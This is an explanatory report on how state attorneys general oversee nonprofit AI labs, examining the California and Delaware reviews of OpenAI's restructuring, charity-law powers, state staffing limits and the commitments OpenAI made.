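# Empowering state attorneys general to oversee AI labs' moves away from nonprofit control

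## What power does a state attorney general have over a nonprofit AI lab?

In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces charity law on the public's behalf. Most of this work concerns hospitals, scholarship funds and dishonest fundraisers. It extended to the AI industry in 2024, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, planned to remove its business from its nonprofit parent's control. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and run from California, so Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California reviewed the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. In October 2025, its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

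The state has a role because a charity has no owners who can sue its directors or vote them out, as shareholders can when they think directors are giving their company away. A charity's beneficiaries are usually a large and vague group, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

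English courts began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and England's attorney general gradually became their main guardian, according to *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (2018), by Carlson and Calder, two assistant attorneys general. American states inherited the role. The law professor Evelyn Brody finds it in essentially every state, under the Latin name *parens patriae*, the sovereign as parent of the country.

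### What a charity's purpose binds

A charity's founders write its purpose into its certificate of incorporation, and the law then holds its property to that purpose. OpenAI's 2015 certificate named the funding of AI research, development and distribution, and declared the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. In 2020 OpenAI rewrote the clause. The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with conducting or funding research as one means. (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

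Directors have wide freedom in how they pursue the nonprofit's purpose, but they can't simply swap it for another good cause. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA School of Law set out the usual procedure in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). The attorney general takes part throughout. A court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court considers a replacement, which must be as close as possible to the old purpose.

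A nonprofit conversion transfers a charity's business or assets, or control over them, to a for-profit company. The familiar case is a charitable hospital that sells itself to a for-profit chain. If the price is fair, the charity can use the proceeds to keep paying for health care, so the attorney general's main concern is the valuation.

OpenAI's original plan, published in December 2024, was harder to judge that way. The nonprofit would have received shares at a fair valuation, given up control, and made grants in fields such as health care, education and science. But a charity that exists to ensure that a technology turns out well may need some control over the technology, and may be unable to buy that control back at any price once it has sold it. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the proposed grantmaking was too far from the nonprofit's original purpose, and doubted that investors' dislike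 of nonprofit control would persuade a court that this purpose had become impracticable. They thought the nonprofit could still give up control if it received fair value (including compensation for the lost control), had an independent board, and spent its time monitoring and reporting on AI companies.

How much an attorney general can oversee depends largely on what counts as the charity's assets. In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to sue. They counted the research, the staff, the intellectual property and the organization that produced them. They also argued that whatever the nonprofit acquired before 2020 was still bound by its older purpose clause, which included an aim to open-source technology where applicable. OpenAI's lawyers replied in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025)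 that the charitable assets were principally the nonprofit's equity in its for-profit arm, which it had received in 2019 at an independently assessed fair value and had never diverted. On that view, an attorney general would mainly check whether the nonprofit's equity was fairly valued.

On the purpose itself, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that without far more capital the lab would lose out to companies with no charitable mission, and that control over a lab that had fallen behind would do little to ensure anything. I don't think the wording of the certificate settles this. The word "ensure" suggests influence over the outcome, but the mention of funding research leaves room for a charity that mainly gives money away. Jennings's aims went well beyond price. Her office wanted the safety mission to come first, the nonprofit to stay in control, and the deal to treat the nonprofit fairly.

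### From annual reports to a lawsuit

An attorney general's powers run from routine paperwork to litigation, and most cases never get as far as a courtroom.

An attorney general's oversight starts with registration. Common law gave attorneys general no routine way to gather information about charities, so states began to pass registration and reporting statutes, starting with New Hampshire in 1943. In California, most charities must register with the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, and report to it every year, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026). The National Association of Attorneys General says such filings can reveal excessive pay, self-dealing or assets that have drifted away from their purpose. But they are a poor way to detect a restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers maintained that it had reported to California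 its 2019 move into a for-profit subsidiary, but the document they cited was a registration renewal from November 2020, some twenty months after OpenAI announced the change.

A notice requirement for major transactions is meant to close that gap. Under section 5913 of the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit must notify the attorney general in writing 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is part of its regular activities or the attorney general has waived the rule. The petitioners argued that OpenAI should have given this notice in 2019. Twenty days is a short time to value an AI company, and the reviews of OpenAI began long before any formal deadline. Jennings opened hers in October 2024 in response to news of the plan. She disclosed it that December in a brief to a federal court, which Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation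 Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) covered.

The attorney general can also demand evidence. Section 12588 of California's Government Code allows the office to investigate whether a charitable corporation is carrying out its purposes, to summon people to give information under oath, and to make them produce books, papers and records of assets. The office often sends a letter first. The Markup reported in January 2025 that Bonta's office had written to OpenAI to ask how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit.

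The attorney general's office and the charity then usually negotiate. The charity may agree to new procedures, periodic reports or outside monitoring, and in return the office drops the matter or settles it. OpenAI's commitments on control and safety came out of such talks.

The attorney general has leverage in the talks because a lawsuit is possible. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop a breach of a charitable trust, correct it or award damages for it. The same section limits when the court may undo a deal or halt its performance, which is one reason to object before the deal closes. Most states have adopted some version of a model nonprofit statute. According to Carlson and Calder, these laws let attorneys general seek to stop a corporation from exceeding its legal powers, remove its directors, place it under a receiver or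 dissolve it.

Attorneys general have dealt with control of a business before. When the trust behind the Milton Hershey School proposed to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, Pennsylvania's attorney general asked a court to make the sale conditional on the court's approval, a case that Brody examines. Their everyday work involves smaller matters. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026), a Delaware case from April 2026, concerned a foundation that had given away about $80,000 without a board after its only director died. Jennings's office accepted the widow as the new director but opposed backdating her appointment, and Magistrate Wright recommended that the court refuse to backdate it.

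An attorney general can enforce a charity's duties but has no right to direct its day-to-day affairs. Courts also apply the business judgment rule, which protects directors whose decisions turn out to be wrong, provided they acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed they were serving the corporation. An attorney general who thinks a lab released a model too early would have to show a breach of duty, not just a difference of opinion about the risk.

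### Approval and non-objection

Jennings issued what her office called a Statement of No Objection to the October 2025 transaction. Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which committed it to "not object". Strictly speaking, neither attorney general approved the transaction, though the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) and MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* suggest that both did.

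Section 5914 of the California Corporations Code requires a nonprofit that runs a health facility to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit buyer. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that this section does not apply to an AI lab. The general rule in section 5913 requires only notice to the attorney general, so a deal can close if the attorney general does not respond.

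A California hospital that wants to give up nonprofit control must satisfy the attorney general before it can proceed. To stop an AI lab from making the same move, the attorney general must build a case, file it and persuade a judge, against a company that can afford a large legal team.

OpenAI still had good reason to want both non-objections. Its lawyers told Bonta that recent investments were conditional on a prompt change of structure, and the petitioners cited a report that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024 would turn into debt if it did not restructure within two years. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI won could have used up much of that time.

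A non-objection also commits the state to less than a licence would. Bonta's non-objection depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information, on the business not changing materially, and on the nonprofit's own board giving its approval. The office expressly reserved all its rights. If it learned that OpenAI had withheld an important fact, it could argue that its promise not to object no longer held.

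### Delaware's claim and California's

Delaware has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI is incorporated there, even though its offices, staff and computers are elsewhere. The state's attorney general has a common-law responsibility to protect the beneficiaries of charities that Delaware law governs, as Wright noted, citing a 1991 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court. That court had treated the attorney general's role in such cases as a general rule since at least *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952).

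California's attorney general relies on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers charities formed in California and similar corporations from other states that do business or hold property there for charitable purposes. OpenAI registered to do business in California in January 2016 and joined the attorney general's registry of charities in 2017, so it could not easily have claimed to be outside the Act.

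It is harder to say which state's law decides whether OpenAI's directors did wrong. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal business, so that a company doesn't face fifty different sets of rules. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* conceded that Delaware law governs matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that the charitable trust over OpenAI's assets should be treated differently. In 2012, a California appeals court had held in *Lidow v. Superior Court* that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had always had its headquarters in California and had built up its assets there.

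OpenAI's lawyers did not address the point. In a footnote, they described jurisdiction and choice of law as questions "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both offices. The California memorandum was a compromise. It cites the Act's reach over out-of-state nonprofits such as OpenAI and sends disputes under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but it measures the directors' duties by Delaware law. This was enough to close the deal, but it did not settle the legal question. A lab that incorporates in one state and works in another can probably expect two reviews, and if the two attorneys general disagreed, it would be uncertain whose standard would win.

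### Why members of the public usually cannot sue

In most states, only the attorney general can sue over the misuse of charitable assets, because no one else has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Courts have mostly refused to let other people sue just because a charity benefits all of humanity.

In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, another dispute over control of a charity, the Delaware judge Marvel (1979) gave the reasons for leaving such suits to the attorney general. Howard Hughes, the institute's founder and sole trustee, died in 1976 without naming a successor. An executive committee took charge and amended the certificate to abolish the trustee's office. Delaware's attorney general sued, together with the administrator of Hughes's estate. The institute accepted that the attorney general could sue but objected to the administrator, and Marvel dismissed him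 from the case. Quoting a treatise on trusts, Marvel reasoned that a charity's beneficiaries are a large and changing class, and often no individual can prove that they will receive anything. If each of them could sue, trustees would spend their time in court. Hughes's estate had no claim either, because Hughes had kept no interest in what he gave away.

California lets slightly more people sue. Besides the attorney general, Section 5142 allows suits by the corporation itself, its officers and directors, its members acting in its name, and people with a property or contractual interest in the assets. The attorney general can also give a private person permission to bring the case as a "relator." In April 2025, Bonta's office refused that status to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was already suing the company, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

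This arrangement depends heavily on one official's judgment. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court case, the attorney general had reviewed planned changes to a charitable college, concluded that they would not harm the public interest, and declined either to sue or to let the objectors sue as relators. The objectors went to court anyway, but they were trustees of the college, and an outsider would have had a much weaker basis for suing.

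### Labs with no charity above them

Charity law gives a state attorney general power over charitable assets. A lab that started as an ordinary company has none, so the attorney general has no charitable purpose to hold it to, however much its work affects the public. This is true of Google and Meta, two of the competitors that OpenAI's lawyers named. Consumer protection and other general laws still apply to them.

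The same goes for a lab that started as a PBC, despite the name. (Confusingly, California calls one kind of charity a "nonprofit public benefit corporation".) A nonprofit can't issue stock or distribute profits to the people who control it, and everything it owns must serve its purpose, whereas a PBC has shareholders and can pay them. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of others the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The petitioners complained that directors who balance interests this way owe no duty to the public, so an attorney general has no beneficiaries to represent.

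OpenAI Group, the PBC that now runs the business, is different because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general can hold the Foundation's directors to their duties, including in how they use that control. Under the original restructuring plan, the charity would have lost control of the lab, and the attorneys general would have been left supervising the nonprofit, its shares and its grants. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, told Jennings and Bonta in *An Open Letter* that they had the power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose but would lose that power if the plan went through.

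## How thinly staffed is state oversight of charities?

Most attorneys general have only a few people to exercise these powers, and many have less than the equivalent of one full-time employee. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study of the state offices that oversee charities. The Urban Institute, a research organization, and Columbia Law School produced it jointly. One author worked for New York's attorney general, and another had retired from the California attorney general's office.

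The team began with the charity laws of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. In 2013 and 2014 it invited 66 offices responsible for charities to complete a questionnaire, and 54 did. It also interviewed officials from 39 offices by telephone. The team promised confidentiality to get frank answers, so the results don't show which state gave which answer.

### Counting the staff

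Lott and colleagues counted about 355 staff in 48 jurisdictions, including lawyers, accountants, investigators and support staff. They measured office size in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one.

| Staff (FTE) | Attorney general's offices | Jurisdictions, with all their charity offices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 16 (39%) | 15 (31%) |
| 1 to 2.9 | 9 (22%) | 10 (21%) |
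| 3 to 4.9 | 6 (15%) | 7 (15%) |
| 5 to 9.9 | 3 (7%) | 7 (15%) |
| 10 or more | 7 (17%) | 9 (19%) |
| Total | 41 | 48 |

More than half of the jurisdictions had fewer than three full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) overseeing charities. In 23 jurisdictions, the attorney general shares this work with another agency, usually the secretary of state. That agency registers the charities and fundraisers that ask the public for money, while the attorney general keeps authority over a charity's assets, governance and changes to its structure. The figures for attorney general's offices are therefore the better guide to oversight of nonprofit conversions. These offices look even smaller on their own, with 25 of the 41 having fewer than three FTEs.

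The national total also hides a wide gap between states. Suppose that each of the 39 jurisdictions with fewer than ten FTEs was at the very top of its band. Together they would have had about 148 FTEs, which leaves more than 200 for the other nine. So well over half of the staff worked in nine places. (This assumes that the 355 are full-time equivalents, as the study's conclusion calls them. Its summary reads more like a count of people, in which case the real capacity was lower.)

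*Toward the Ideal of Uniformity, Transparency and Efficiency in State Regulation* (Gano and Emerson, 2025) puts the number of American charities at about 1.4 million. That is roughly 3,900 for each of the 355 staff, or about half an hour per charity in a working year of 2,000 hours. This estimate is crude, partly because the staff figure is more than ten years older than the charity figure. Using the round million charities that Lott and colleagues mention lowers it to about 2,800 per staff member. Many charities are tiny and need almost no attention, while a large hospital system can occupy a whole team. A charity that raises money nationally has to register in dozens of states, so it adds to the work of many offices.

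The survey is old, but people in the field still rely on it. Gano and Emerson, both retired state charity officials, repeat its finding that most states have fewer than three full-time-equivalent staff. They also write that only 9 percent of states have ten or more, but this looks like a slip, because the survey's table lists nine jurisdictions, or 19 percent.

Staffing probably hasn't improved much since the survey. About half of the offices told Lott and colleagues that their staff numbers had not changed since the recession began in 2008. Staff had grown at another 31 percent, more often at large offices. Only 13 percent had lost staff, but many offices had few to cut.

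In *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman et al., 2025), ten officials from state charity offices and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that state resources for oversight had stayed largely static while the number of charities kept rising. More than 300,000 new charities gained tax-exempt status from 2020 through 2023. In some states, they wrote, a single lawyer handles charities, less than full time. These officials know the offices well, but their account isn't fully independent confirmation, because officials have an obvious interest in larger budgets and Goldman also worked on the 2016 study.

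State offices also complained that the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) now does less of the screening. Since 2014, small charities have been able to apply for tax exemption on a much shorter form. A study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which Atkins and colleagues cite, found that between 26 and 46 percent of the organizations approved on that form from 2015 to 2019 did not qualify. The IRS examines fewer than 1 percent of tax-exempt organizations a year. Some state offices therefore no longer trust the federal decision and check new charities more closely themselves.

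### Paperwork, letters and settlements

According to Gano and Emerson, states use most of their charity oversight resources to process registrations and chase charities that fail to register, which leaves less for finding fraud or waste. In small offices, the permanent employees know how to run a registry but are not trained investigators, so the office borrows lawyers and investigators from elsewhere when a case comes up. States also duplicate one another's work, because 32 of them have built separate online filing systems that don't exchange data.

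Most cases start when someone outside the state office spots the problem. Gano and Emerson list complaints, legally required notices and media reports as the usual triggers. In an interview with the Nonprofit Quarterly, *The Shifting Boundaries of Nonprofit Regulation and Enforcement*, Lott (2016) named whistle-blowers as one of the most frequent sources, since offices never have the resources to look for every problem themselves. NASCO, the association of state charity officials, compiled a sample of cases from 2023–24 in its *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation*. One began with a Washington Post story about a police lodge in the District of Columbia that was illegally selling liquor to raise money.

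Complaints from donors or employees may eventually expose a dishonest fundraiser. They are less suited to catching a change in a nonprofit's structure, which can be open and still hard for an outsider to understand. Notice requirements help, but Lott and colleagues found that only about a third of the attorney general's offices they reviewed were entitled to notice when a charity sold its assets, and only 14 percent when it amended its articles of incorporation. OpenAI changed its stated purpose through such an amendment in 2020.

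Some charities also ignore the notice rules. In a California case from the NASCO sample, a charity for young Black men sold its main asset, a building in Inglewood, without telling the attorney general. In 2017, it used the money to pay two people $2.4 million for 25 years of past service. The attorney general's office recovered $1.7 million in a settlement, which appears among the cases for 2023–24.

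Settlements like this are common. Of the offices that answered the survey, 98 percent wrote to charities about violations, 88 percent obtained settlement agreements, and 85 percent resolved matters informally. Seventy-nine percent also sought injunctions, so most offices go to court at least sometimes. These figures show how many offices use each tool, not how often they use it. Lott said in the interview that letters and phone calls were by far the most frequent form of enforcement.

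Attorneys general often resolve problems privately, and only partly because they are short of staff. They often do so even when they have the resources to sue, because a public lawsuit can frighten away donors and hurt the charity they are trying to protect. Lott warned that outsiders therefore don't know how much enforcement there is, but insisted that every jurisdiction was doing something.

Staff experience matters as well as staff numbers. When the researchers asked 39 offices about their most common areas of enforcement, 62 percent named fundraising abuses and 36 percent named governance. A nonprofit conversion requires other skills, such as valuing a private company and reading its financing agreements. Atkins and colleagues write that a failing college or a merger of nonprofit hospitals can strain a small office, because the litigation can be massive and hospital deals often require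 outside experts. Overseeing the conversion of a leading AI lab would be at least as demanding.

### California and Delaware

Neither California nor Delaware shares the job with a separate state agency, so in both states the attorney general's office does all of it.

California's charity office, the Charitable Trusts Section, is part of the state's Department of Justice. The State of California's *Department of Justice*, the department's chapter of the governor's proposed budget for 2025–26, lists about $1.3 billion in total spending and about 6,200 positions. The budget's main staffing table includes the section's lawyers in a legal division of nearly 2,200 positions, alongside lawyers who handle antitrust, civil rights, criminal appeals and many other matters.

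One budget line relates directly to charities: the Registry of Charities and Fundraisers Fund, which spent $8.2 million in 2023–24 and would get $10.5 million in 2025–26 under the governor's proposal. That is less than 1 percent of the department's spending, though it isn't the section's whole budget. The fund alone could pay for far more than ten people, so California is very likely one of the nine best-staffed jurisdictions. The governor also asked for 122 positions for new work across the department, mostly on firearms, fingerprints and background checks. None of them was for overseeing charities, although the office was already looking into OpenAI's plans.

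Delaware's charity staff are harder to count. The state's budget pages list six divisions in its Department of Justice, and none is specifically for charities. The Consumer Protection Unit oversees charities, but it also has primary responsibility for more than two dozen consumer laws, on subjects including antitrust, data security, telemarketing and health spas, according to the department. The whole Division of Fraud and Consumer Protection had 76 employees in early 2022, according to the magazine Delaware Lawyer (2022). They also handled securities fraud, white-collar crime and Medicaid fraud, so probably only a small fraction of them worked on charities.

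A case like OpenAI's is also unusual for Delaware. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reported that, according to Jennings's spokesperson, the state seldom intervenes over a corporation's charter, and when it does, the questions usually concern nonprofit hospitals. It also reported that Jennings hired outside lawyers and financial analysts to support the division's director in the talks. Because companies from all over the country incorporate in Delaware, its attorney general can end up responsible for a nonprofit whose business is far larger than anything the small state's own population would generate.

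### Would more staff prevent misuse?

The evidence that larger offices protect charitable assets better is weak. Lott and colleagues found no statistical relationship between an office's size and its use of most enforcement tools, though large offices were more likely to seek criminal penalties and to recover money for the charity.

That result is weak evidence of how much enforcement each office carries out. The survey recorded only whether an office used a tool at all, so an office that had sought one injunction in five years would count the same as one that sought them every month. Only about 40 offices answered these questions, so the survey could also have missed a real difference.

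Adelstein and Boris came closer to finding an effect in *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* They divided each state's charity staff by its number of public charities. States where two agencies share oversight had more staff per charity, on average, than states where the attorney general works alone. The states with shared oversight also reported more kinds of public education and more ways of enforcing registration. Adelstein and Boris called these findings preliminary and noted that they had no data on the amount or strength of enforcement. Some of the difference in reported activities may come from the method, because a state with two offices has two chances to report each one. Stricter enforcement of registration rules also would not necessarily help an attorney general judge a conversion.

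Small offices can also work with other regulators. In 2015 the FTC joined all 50 states and the District of Columbia in suing four sham cancer charities that had taken more than $187 million from donors. Atkins and colleagues say such cooperation lets a small office work more like a large one, because it can draw on other states' expertise and model court filings. But cooperation is slow. Lott said the cancer case took four years, although the facts were not seriously in dispute.

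An attorney general can sometimes protect a large charitable asset with very little staff time. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, its creditors wanted access to the Detroit Institute of Arts' collection, worth about $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued a formal opinion that a charitable trust covered the art. The bankruptcy court later concluded that the attorney general and the museum would almost certainly win at trial. Atkins and colleagues credit the opinion with saving the collection. The opinion worked partly because the legal question was fairly clear, whereas an AI lab's purpose clause may leave much more room for argument.

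Researchers would need to know how much misuse there is to find out whether staffing prevents it. Case counts don't measure this, because a better-staffed office may uncover more violations even while it deters others. Researchers would also need to know what states spend. Lott and colleagues asked the offices about funding, but judged the answers "neither useful nor valid". They concluded that nobody can say whether states should spend more until someone establishes a baseline of spending.

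## What did California and Delaware obtain from OpenAI, and has it held?

The two attorneys general got OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in control of the business and to make commitments on safety and governance. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI complied with the literal terms of the main structural commitments in the first year. But both states have since demanded evidence about its safety practices, and in November 2026 California sued.

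### How OpenAI came to drop its first plan

Jennings opened Delaware's review on October 9, 2024. That month, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said that the nonprofit would survive any restructuring and receive full value for its stake in the for-profit arm (Axios, *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, 2024), but he did not promise that it would keep control.

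Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on December 6. Later that month, OpenAI published its plan to end nonprofit control. Opposition grew in the spring of 2025, when the Not For Private Gain campaign published its open letter to both attorneys general and the coalition of nonprofits petitioned Bonta to sue.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI still planned to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC, and it continued to argue that it needed a simpler structure to raise capital.

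The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. An attorney general's office has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI's own announcement also mentioned its talks with the two offices. Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were putting pressure on the company at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much the attorneys general contributed. They did have leverage that the campaigners lacked, because OpenAI wanted a non-objection from each of them before it closed the deal.

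Jennings's office then spent months on the revised plan, with help from independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company. OpenAI gave California formal notice on October 10 and 13, and Bonta's office signed the memorandum on October 27. This interval was shorter than the 20 days' notice that California law normally requires, so most of the scrutiny must have come earlier. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation and negotiations lasting a year and a half.

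### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's promises to California are in the memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed. When Delaware Attorney General Jennings's office announced its decision not to object, it listed the commitments she had required. The two lists overlap heavily, though California's is more detailed.

| Subject | California memorandum | Delaware's announcement |
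|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors while it holds its Class N shares | Same powers, with no mention of Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission | Same |
| Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release | Same |
| Foundation-only directors | The committee's chair, plus one more within a year | At least two within a year, including the chair |
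| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before certain major changes | Advance notice of significant changes in governance |
| Meetings with the attorney general | Foundation directors twice a year, senior OpenAI Group staff quarterly | Not listed |
| Public reports on the mission | At least once a year | Not listed |

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to choose the company's directors. While the Foundation holds these shares, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the company's mission, sell the company or its important assets, or create other shares that can vote for directors. Outside investors can therefore own most of the company without being able to elect its board.

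The Foundation's control of OpenAI does not depend on its 26 percent ownership stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in their Fortune op-ed, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations that has criticized the restructuring. They consider this a risk that investors should hear about before OpenAI goes public. It also protects the Foundation, because new share sales can shrink its stake without weakening its control.

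Delaware law normally requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. The commitment on safety decisions is an exception, because OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to disregard shareholders' interests on safety and security issues.

The Safety and Security Committee is supposed to apply this rule to OpenAI's models. It oversees safety in development and deployment, and OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can stop a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

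### What the wording leaves open

The promise of nonprofit control lasts only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

The notice clause may not fully cover a decision by the Foundation to give up its Class N shares. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The list does not mention giving up the shares. A court might well treat that as a change of control, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding a few words.

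Receiving notice also doesn't give the attorney general the power to block a decision. If the Foundation's directors decided to surrender control, the attorney general would have three weeks to persuade them otherwise or go to court. There, the attorney general could argue that the directors were breaching the duties they still owed to the charity's mission, which is much the same case the state would have had to bring against the original plan.

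Aguilar and Bracy also criticize OpenAI Group's charter for not defining "safety and security decisions." The term clearly covers whether to release a model that has failed a safety test. It is less clear whether it covers shortening testing to match a competitor's launch date or moving computing power from safety research to a new product. If the directors classify such a choice as commercial, they can weigh investors' interests again. The rule therefore depends partly on who classifies the decision, and the memorandum has no procedure for classifying decisions.

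Several other clauses are weaker than they look. OpenAI Group must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board determines who is independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides that training with outside lawyers. Other clauses restate duties that the Foundation's directors already had under Delaware law.

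The memorandum sets no penalties. If OpenAI broke a promise, Bonta's office would have to ask the San Francisco court to enforce it, and a judge would decide the remedy. The promises are somewhat durable because neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

### Did the two offices get enough?

Bonta said in his statement that the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose and that OpenAI would put safety first. The best argument for the settlement is that it improves on the December 2024 plan by letting the charity replace the company's directors and stop a release. The offices also avoided a lawsuit over OpenAI's purpose clause, a case they could have lost.

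Critics doubt that this control means much in practice. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged both attorneys general to reject a version of the deal that would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. That month, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he returned within days. If the board could not enforce its most important decision then, its directors may hesitate to use the power that the attorneys general preserved.

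The episode is good evidence that formal control can fail under pressure from employees and investors. Formal control still has some value, because without it the attorneys general could not have used charity law to constrain the lab.

The size of the stake is harder to judge, because neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement gives a figure for it. California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, while Delaware had an analysis by Moelis. By December 2026 the Foundation had $167 billion and was the country's largest charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That sum doesn't show whether the nonprofit got a fair price, because nobody knows what full control of OpenAI was worth. If most of the Foundation's wealth is still in OpenAI shares, it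 also has its own reason to want a high share price.

The law professor Lévesque (2026) raises a broader objection in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. She compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both adopted unusual structures to protect a mission. She concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts in favor of financial interests, partly because AI is so expensive that they must keep raising money. If she is right, the settlement's main weakness is that it left OpenAI just as dependent on investors. But three companies are a small sample, and the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety was only about a year old when her report appeared.

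### The first year

The settlement's clearest deadline was for appointing a second Foundation-only director. The Foundation met it about seven weeks early, on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics published a year after the settlement, records the appointment and concludes that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not their intent. The critics are probably from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since the report card links to documents on the same file host as the coalition's letters.

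Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on OpenAI Group's board. Two of the nine, the financial executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Christiano and Kolter, who sit only on the Foundation's board, can ask awkward questions, and Kolter's committee has its own powers, but they can't outvote the other nine on whether to replace OpenAI Group's directors or give up the Class N shares.

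Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two directors not serve on OpenAI Group's board. California's condition is ambiguous. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, who was never on OpenAI Group's board, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors at that time should have left OpenAI Group's board, but according to the report card, none of those still on the Foundation's board has done so. If it refers to the deadline a year later, a newcomer is enough. The critics accepted the second reading.

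Their report card is less reliable on what OpenAI promised about safety. The critics cite Not For Private Gain's reasonable doubts about relying on a handful of part-time directors, but they are wrong that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the Safety and Security Committee properly. The memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to lend the Foundation staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore get more help if the Foundation's directors asked for it, but the attorneys general did not set a minimum.

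The critics also complain that OpenAI has closed four safety teams over about two years and removed the word "safety" from its mission statement. Neither would clearly breach the memorandum, which does not require OpenAI to keep particular teams and protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

The critics' list of business dealings is also hard to assess from outside. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The critics say Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held personal stakes in Cerebras. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but such policies usually allow a deal like this if the directors involved disclose their interest and take no part in the decision. An outsider would need the board's records to know whether they did.

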